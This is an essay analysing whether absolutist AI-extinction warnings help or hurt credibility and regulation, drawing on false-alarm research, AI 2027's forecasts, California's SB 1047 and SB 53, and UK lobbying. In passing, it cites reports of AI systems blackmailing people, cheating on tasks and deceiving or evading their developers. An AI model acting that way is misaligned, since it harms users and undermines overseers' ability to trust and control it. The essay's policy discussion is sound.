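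More cautious wording probably wouldn't have made much difference. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would expect 800 million deaths on average, which is more than enough for a person seeking an excuse for violence. It is a terrible excuse, since killing one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals. People have also committed violence over AI for much smaller reasons. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre and left a note that read "No data centers". Police hadn't given a motive, but the note didn't mention extinction.

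### Whether hedged warnings fare better

If absolutist wording were the main cause of these dismissals, critics should go easier on people who hedge. Mostly they don't:

| Speaker | The warning or proposal | A critic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | Krishnan called the firebombing its "logical outcome" |
| Coxon | AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade | Stauffer asked whether it was a "PR stunt" |
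| Alexander | A chance of between one in five and one in three | Pinker called such odds "moods with decimal points" |
| Amodei | Laws on testing and auditing frontier models | Sacks called it "regulatory capture" |

Amodei's warnings have also annoyed politicians who are not especially hostile to AI rules. Curi quotes a letter in which Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Other lawmakers told her that AI executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. This complaint doesn't apply to MIRI, whose message is consistent.

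The table can't show that wording makes no difference, because the speakers differ in many other ways. Sacks's charge depends on Amodei running a company, and he would presumably have made it however Amodei phrased the danger. The book is also easier to attack than Amodei's plan. Its opponents only have to repeat its title, while opponents of the plan have to explain fixed costs to people who have never heard of them. So opponents would probably call any strong regulation extreme, but absolutist campaigners make it quicker for them to do so.

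It is much less clear whether any of this changes people's minds, because nobody seems to have tested whether voters like an AI law less when its opponents call its supporters doomers. Years of name-calling haven't made the public fond of AI. Curi cites an October poll in which most Americans thought it was bad for society. But someone can hate AI because of her electricity bill and still dismiss people who expect it to cause human extinction.

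The months after the firebombing are better evidence of whether Krishnan and Lehane discredited extinction warnings in April. When Coxon posted one in September, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, which suggests that they hadn't. AI had become more frightening over the summer, though, so the accusation may have done some damage that events then outweighed. Lehane himself called for mandatory national safety requirements the day after Coxon's post, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He had objected in April to the way people talked about AI, not to rules for it, but some state legislators doubt that he wants strong ones. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company's real aim was to stop states from regulating AI.

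## What happens to credibility when disaster does not arrive

Campaigners could also lose credibility even if opponents never attack them, because years may pass without a disaster. Some people who fear AI began to worry about this in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. They imagined a scenario in which dangerous AI was still more than ten years away. By 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some familiar harms but nothing like extinction, and politicians who had repeated the warnings would feel foolish. When AI later became dangerous, nobody would want to hear from the same people again.

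Sceptics make a similar argument. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

One reply is that AI will keep getting more impressive, so few people will think the warnings were silly even if they came early. But impressive AI could also reassure people if they use it every day and nothing terrible happens to them.

The 2023 warnings don't seem to have exhausted politicians' patience so far, judging by how Congress reacted to Coxon three years later. But this is a weak test of the false-alarm argument, which is about what happens if alarming developments stop, because AI had become more alarming in the meantime.

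### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

Most research on false alarms is about natural hazards. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. If people stop listening after a few false alarms, people in places with more of them should be less likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found signs in US casualty records from 1986 to 2004 that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They inferred people's responses to the warnings from the casualties and did not observe them directly.

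Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of severe weather what they had done in response. Where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas, and a county's ratio did not predict its residents' ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors. It's hard to see how false alarms could put people off without their noticing, so the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result.

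Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Participants who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

False alarms may therefore make people somewhat less careful, but they don't produce the total disbelief of the fable. This is mildly reassuring for AI campaigners, although staying credible is harder for them than for weather forecasters. About one in four tornado warnings is correct, and people have seen pictures of flattened houses. Nobody would survive to record a correct extinction warning, so the observed false-alarm ratio will always be 100%. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only a few minutes, whereas halting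 AI could delay medical and economic progress by years, and people may be less forgiving of a mistake with such large consequences.

People also care why an alarm was false. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, about 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that happened not to occur, and 35% as a warning without good cause. A few thought the forecasters had lied. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, which can limit scepticism afterwards. An AI campaigner could do this by publishing her reasons with her conclusion, so that people can later judge whether the warning was sensible when she made it.

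### Forecasts of climate apocalypse

Climate campaigners offer a closer comparison because some have predicted global catastrophe. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviews a set of these forecasts and points out that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned it far more often than others did, so Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than science. They also think that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility.

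If the same is true of AI, most people will remember the warnings with the fewest caveats and judge the whole field by them. A careful researcher could then lose credibility because of a forecast she never made. But online presence measures attention, not belief, so the pattern doesn't show how much trust anyone lost when a date passed. Coxon's hedged post is also an exception to the pattern.

### A warning without a date

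"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" includes no date. The sentence is a conditional, so it would be refuted only if somebody built superintelligence and people survived. Another ten years without superintelligence would be consistent with it.

MIRI also says it is unsure about timing. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped build the first aeroplane two years later. MIRI would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It concludes that governments have to act before anyone knows how much time is left.

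*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts extinction only if someone builds superintelligence, but many people will count the warning as a failure if they are alive in 2035. They may forget the condition or disagree about what counts as superintelligence. AI companies have a commercial reason to call a product superintelligent before it is, and once one does, its customers will see that the predicted extinction hasn't happened. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the product doesn't meet their definition, and they might be right, but they would sound as if they were changing the definition after the fact.

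Speakers also imply a timeline that the sentence doesn't state. Soares does this by not saving for retirement, and *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, reports similar reasoning from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. A listener can reasonably treat such behaviour as a forecast.

People may count forecasts as wrong before their time is up. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly say he was wrong until 2043. Critics also treat requests for precautions as predictions. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* notes that there were "no worldwide Pentagon hacks" after companies released models large enough that campaigners had wanted governments to regulate them. But someone can want every such model regulated without expecting each one to cause a disaster. The calm Freethink described also didn't last,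 as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### The trouble with a claim that cannot expire

Critics object to a warning without a date for a different reason, which is that no evidence could count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and compares its methods to theology. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument deserves a reply.

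Barnett and colleagues accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory to make predictions about today's AI that could turn out wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its real motives, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

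The cookie comparison is a little weak, because we know much more about what office workers want than about what goes on inside an AI, but the reasoning behind it is better. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people and cheating on tasks as signs of alien drives. An observation can support a theory only if its absence would have counted at least slightly against the theory. So if blackmail is evidence for their theory, years of AI systems behaving well must be some evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues also argue that blackmail and cheating are poor evidence that AI is alien, because both are very human things to do.

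This objection weakens the case for the message's certainty more than the case for its severity. Engineers can calculate how much weight would collapse a bridge without collapsing it, because they have tested their theory of steel in thousands of other ways. No theory of AI motives has passed that many tests, which is an equally good reason not to be 95% sure that superintelligence would kill us or 95% sure that it wouldn't.

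### How AI 2027 has aged

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors gave dates and numbers that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They had also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

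Their forecasts have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's even-odds date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The group complained that journalists had treated 2027 as a confident prediction when it was only the most likely single year, and that some had compared it with a new figure of a different kind.

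The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.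 In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they want an industry-wide pause.

The people who laughed at the delay in January therefore did so too soon. But the forecasters have given many different dates in under two years, and someone who sees only the changes may conclude that they are guessing. Wennerberg opened his response to the November forecast with "The AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines", although the update made their original scenario look better.

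How much trust should a forecaster lose when a date passes? Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker knows what he is talking about. If he does, his stated probability is right. If he doesn't, the true chance of disaster by the date is only 5%. The date then passes without a disaster:

| Chance of disaster the speaker gave | Chance he knows what he is talking about, after the date |
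|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 49% |

If the disaster does not arrive, a speaker who called it certain loses all credibility, one who gave even odds loses about a third, and one who said 10% loses almost none. The experiments on confident advisers who turn out to be wrong suggest the same pattern. The conditional claim in the book's title risks even less credibility because it sets no deadline. But hedged and conditional claims protect a speaker only if people remember exactly what was claimed, and newspapers were getting the claims in *AI 2027* wrong within a year.

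### Disasters that people prevent

Campaigners can also look wrong when people heed their warning and prevent the disaster. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits and would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, governments paid billions for the work, and the United States and Russia cooperated so that a glitch in their warning systems wouldn't start a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. Many people decided that the Year 2000 bug had been a needless panic, and critics of AI warnings still cite it as one.

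Evidence could settle whether the Y2K repairs were needed. Before 2000, a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the software fail. Afterwards, researchers could compare organisations that had made the repairs with ones that hadn't. Neither test would be possible with superintelligence, because nobody can safely try it out first, and a halt has to cover every country to work, which leaves no unprotected country for comparison.

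A successful halt would look like a false alarm, because in both cases no disaster arrives. After ten uneventful years, voters would remember the predictions of death, see that the disaster had not come and wonder why they were still doing without better AI. The pressure to lift the halt would grow even if the danger hadn't changed. Campaigners could prepare for this by saying from the start that if a halt works, no disaster will occur.

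The Year 2000 bug was an easier problem than AI. It had a fixed deadline and programmers knew how to repair it, so governments were fairly confident by the end of 1999. Ridicule of the warnings came too late to matter because the computers already worked, but warnings about AI could be ridiculed while a halt to development is still needed.

### If there is little time left

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 might see little reason to protect her reputation for 2035. She may reason that if she is right and nobody stops it, no one will be alive to judge her, and that being wrong would only embarrass her.

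The argument has a gap, because being wrong about the date doesn't mean the danger has gone away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blunt warning raises the chance of preventing a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if superintelligence comes soon, but lowers it by 3 points if superintelligence comes later, when people remember the false alarm. Someone should then be blunt only if she thinks the chance that it comes soon is above 60%. At 80%, a blunt warning adds 1 point on average, while at 50% it subtracts half a point.

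Future credibility is therefore irrelevant only to someone who is both more worried than most people and quite sure when disaster will arrive, and MIRI says that it isn't sure of the date. A failed prediction can also hurt advocates who didn't make it. If a well-known campaigner names a year and it passes without disaster, senators may stop returning calls from moderates who never mentioned a year.

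A campaigner can avoid much of this loss of credibility by stating the danger bluntly without committing to a date. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that it might come in two years or in twenty, without contradicting anything they believe. Admitting that the date is uncertain would make the warning sound less urgent, and if Rode and Fischbeck's result applies to AI, fewer people would share it. But they could still give the same warning in 2029 if no disaster had happened by then.

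## Which kinds of regulation the message helps or hinders

Whether a warning helps the case for regulation depends on which law the campaigner wants. A rule that makes AI companies report accidents and a ban on superintelligence are both regulation, but legislators need different reasons to vote for them. A legislator who thinks AI might do serious damage has enough reason to support accident reporting. She would also have to think that nothing milder would work before supporting a ban, which could cost her country an enormous amount of money.

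Someone who believes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has strong reason to want a halt to AI development and little reason to care about incident reports. California now gives AI companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, but a report can't help if the incident kills everyone. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks engineers can learn from smaller accidents, has more reason to want the reports.

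In theory, then, an absolutist message could help the case for a halt and hurt the case for a reporting rule. But after Coxon's post, members of Congress used the same warning to promote whatever bills they already had, so a frightening message could also help a modest law that is already ready.

### California's vetoed bill

The most informative case is SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), mainly covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a "critical harm", be able to shut it down, and pay outside auditors to check their compliance every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

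Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on the power grid. They also included mass casualties caused by an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. This last harm is about as close as the bill came to the danger that worries MIRI, and the bill's findings and definitions never mention extinction.

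Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 brought up existential risk anyway. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". He wrote that "Terminator" risks, whatever people thought of them, "are not the focus of this legislation", and that the bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on banks.

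This was a fair description of the bill's text, which left out extinction, but the subject still entered the debate because Wiener's allies were famous for warning about it. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, co-sponsored the bill. In a letter to California's leaders, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had responded to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things".

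The bill still passed, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even when they did basic tasks, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

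Some of the bill's supporters didn't believe Newsom, because hardly anyone had asked for tougher rules on small models. They suspected that he was repaying rich donors who disliked the bill. If they are right, the bill's wording made little difference. But if Newsom meant what he wrote, more talk of extinction would probably have hurt, because nobody can cite a past case of it as evidence.

### What naming extinction might have changed

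Soares thinks the bill itself, not just the speeches for it, should have named the threat of extinction and dealt with it directly. He recalls saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he admits this could be hindsight.

He also thinks the actual bill may have done harm. It treated AI much like any other industry, so Republicans such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance could oppose it as an attack on a promising new business, while Newsom and Nancy Pelosi settled into a position against doing much.

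A commenter on Soares's post about courage replied that a more restrictive bill than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack. The commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and ruled out the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it. The commenter also thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what regulation should do.

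The commenter is probably right about the votes, and Soares hardly disputes it. He points out that Newsom vetoed the actual bill, so a different one could not have done worse. That is true of the bill itself, but Newsom also promised to keep working on the subject, and he might have been less willing to if the bill had been about everyone dying.

Soares complained that SB 1047 made annual safety reports look sufficient, but this understates the bill, which would have stopped companies from releasing some models. Newsom made a similar complaint when he wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He may not have taken the idea from people who want a halt, but it shows how a politician can use their argument against an incremental law. If a campaigner insists that anything short of a ban is useless, an opponent can cite her to reject the law without supporting a ban.

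### A milder law that mentions loss of control

The veto of SB 1047 led to a second bill, SB 53. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and a working group he announced in 2024 helped lay the groundwork. Wiener wrote both bills and, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

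| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report serious incidents |
| Very dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Threshold for harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
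| AI that acts on its own | Crimes committed with limited human oversight | "Loss of control", including models that evade their developers |

Surprisingly, the milder law is more open about AI escaping human control. Its full text in AGORA's database of AI policies, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists "loss of control" among the catastrophic risks. It also requires companies to report some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Legislators were thus willing to name a danger close to the one MIRI warns about, though their law required much less than MIRI proposes. They didn't mention extinction, and a few words in a long list don't amount to a dire warning.

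In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California talks cheerfully about "commonsense guardrails" and says the law will help the state boost innovation. This wording may have helped, but Wiener changed the bill's contents far more than the wording. A California State Senate press release explains that SB 53 legally requires safety practices that several companies had already adopted. A governor worried about the industry would find that reassuring however Wiener described the danger.

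GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest AI companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against SB 53. So avoiding talk of doom and asking for less doesn't guarantee moderates the industry's goodwill.

Other states have since gone further. New York enacted its own frontier AI law in December 2025, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted one that requires annual independent audits, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 doesn't. This is what we would expect if Levin's strategy of small wins works. But President Trump has created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, so the gains may not last.

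### Persuading legislators one at a time

While SB 1047's supporters mostly argued about a bill, ControlAI began in Britain by explaining the danger to politicians individually. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. She asked them to support a statement that begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

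When she first showed it to staffers and MPs, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred parliamentarians have now signed it, including a former minister for AI. The first ten were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues.

This is good evidence that the word doesn't frighten politicians away, but not for absolutist messaging. The statement refers to a "risk", credits the warning to experts and calls only for the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez also advises campaigners to be open about how certain they are, because politicians hear from confident people all day and have learned to distrust them.

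About three full-time policy advisers had won 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza. About 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also probably more open to persuasion than those who don't.

ControlAI's campaign still has the support of few MPs. Of its 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, though that is an easier request, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI also talks mostly to politicians who don't control the government's programme. Between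 late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI.

García Martínez says that once politicians understood the problem, she could talk to them about prohibiting superintelligence. In March 2026, 11 MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, who drafted it with ControlAI's help, later introduced the organisation's bill against superintelligence. Parliament has passed neither, but the sequence suggests that campaigners who start with a modest request can still ask for stronger laws later.

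Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to a halt, however. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. But when Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, asked her what success would look like, she wanted guardrails and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. That investment could add another competitor to the race, depending on what the government bought.

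Some people who brief politicians think policymakers' unfamiliarity with the danger from AI is a bigger problem than how warnings are worded. An adviser who speaks to ministers' staff and senior civil servants in Europe estimates that about 2% of the policymakers he meets know enough about the danger to have an opinion, 10% have mostly heard people dismiss it, and 88% have never discussed it. Only one policymaker he knows has ever mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to him.

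His percentages are rough guesses about the people he happens to meet, but ControlAI's results support his point. If half of the politicians briefed sign, even a perfect message could only double the number of signatures per briefing. Hiring more people to give briefings could raise the total much more, at least until they run out of politicians willing to meet them.

### Amodei's incremental programme

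In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that a severe danger justifies limited rules, but he opposes a general pause. The leading AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing and evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

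His programme goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. In 2024 Wiener defended his bill by pointing out that it did not make companies get government permission before developing a model, which he called an "overly invasive approach". Two years later, the head of a leading AI company wants the government to be able to stop a training run. He could still fail, and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture shows that he can be attacked even when his demands are moderate.

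The absolutist message gives the least support to the 60-to-90-day wait. Three months of checking could prevent a disaster if engineers can find and fix an AI's faults, but if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the wait only postpones extinction by three months. A senator who accepts their argument can still vote for Amodei's rules as better than nothing, but she has less reason to work for them. The power to block training is more useful to her, because a government that thought the danger was great enough could use it to impose something close to a halt.

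### Putting numbers on the choice

In an online discussion of AI regulation, one commenter used invented numbers to explain why he preferred limited rules. He imagined one strategy with a 50% chance of saving humanity if AI advances slowly, with warnings along the way, but no chance if it advances very fast, and another with a 5% chance at either speed. The example can serve as a simple model of the dispute between moderates and MIRI, with the first strategy as the moderate one and the second as the radical one.

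The commenter thought there was an 80% chance that progress would be slow. On that estimate, the moderate strategy has a 40% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5) and the radical one has a 5% chance. The radical strategy is more likely to succeed only if the chance of slow progress is below 10%, because 10% of 50% is 5%.

The apparently overwhelming case for moderation depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance that moderate rules would work if progress is slow. Someone who puts that chance at only 10% should prefer the radical strategy whenever the chance of slow progress is below one half. MIRI's supporters mostly doubt the 50% figure, so the calculation won't persuade them.

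More importantly, the model treats the two strategies as alternatives that don't affect each other. In reality different people pursue both at once. If the strategies were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 43%, so adding radicals to the moderates' campaign would be worth 3 percentage points. But suppose the radicals also change the moderates' chance of success when progress is slow:

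| Moderates' chance if progress is slow | Chance that either strategy succeeds |
|---|---|
| 54%, because radicals help them | 46% |
| 50%, because radicals make no difference | 43% |
| 46%, because radicals hurt them | 40% |
| 40%, because radicals hurt them more | 35% |

If the radicals lower the moderates' chance of success by 4 points, they cancel out their own contribution. If they lower it by 10, everyone would be safer without the radicals. The experiments on radical groups found small effects in both directions and measured public support, not success, so we can't use them to determine which row is right.

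The model also assumes that campaigners choose once and never learn more. A moderate who sees progress speeding up could start to demand a halt, and her earlier work might help if officials already had the power to inspect AI companies, but she might notice the speedup too late. The model counts only survival, so it leaves out the medical and economic progress that a halt would delay.

### Starting with jobs, children or data centres

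A campaigner who wants strong rules on frontier AI could avoid choosing between absolutist and hedged warnings by first recruiting people on jobs, children and the environment, and explaining superintelligence later. People seem to find those issues more compelling than extinction.

Supporters of this strategy cite Britain's Online Safety Act. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful posts Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament then passed a law that covers far more than one app or one kind of post, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. In the same way, a law about chatbots and children could create a regulator that later checks more dangerous systems.

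The precedent is encouraging, but the regulator would need the right powers. An official who checks whether a chatbot is suitable for teenagers sees a finished product, while the systems that MIRI fears most might do their damage inside the company before release. SB 53 at least makes large developers submit summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally. A child-safety law would have no obvious reason to require this.

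Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI thinking about how to recruit people through concerns other than extinction has given up on the strategy. He had thought it would work as it does in veganism, where people who stop eating meat for environmental reasons often come to care about animals too. But recruiting people this way was harder than he expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention, and he now thinks they would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction even if they had worked.

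He concluded that PauseAI should put extinction "front-and-centre" in everything it does, even when it protests about something smaller. For example, when the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments the company had made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch were partly about extinction.

His experience is useful because he had wanted the opposite strategy to work. But it comes from one group, and artists can see from its name that it wants to pause AI, when many of them may only want to be paid for their work. By contrast, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown" and would not join a movement devoted to it, but would join one that opposed the harm AI is already doing.

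The campaign for SB 1047 suggests that a bill can attract allies more easily than a movement can. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, although its members worried mainly about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. Some actors who backed the bill dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. They could pressure Newsom without joining PauseAI or changing their minds about superintelligence.

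After the veto, some of the bill's supporters talked about allying with unions and other critics of AI. Dean Ball, in *What Comes After SB 1047*, urged them not to, because he feared that AI safety would become a general campaign against technology. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which is roughly what Wiener did with SB 53. That was good advice for a transparency law, but a halt would be much harder to split up. Its supporters would probably need votes from unions as well as from people who fear extinction, and they would have to keep the unions' support even if an AI company offered actors a generous contract.
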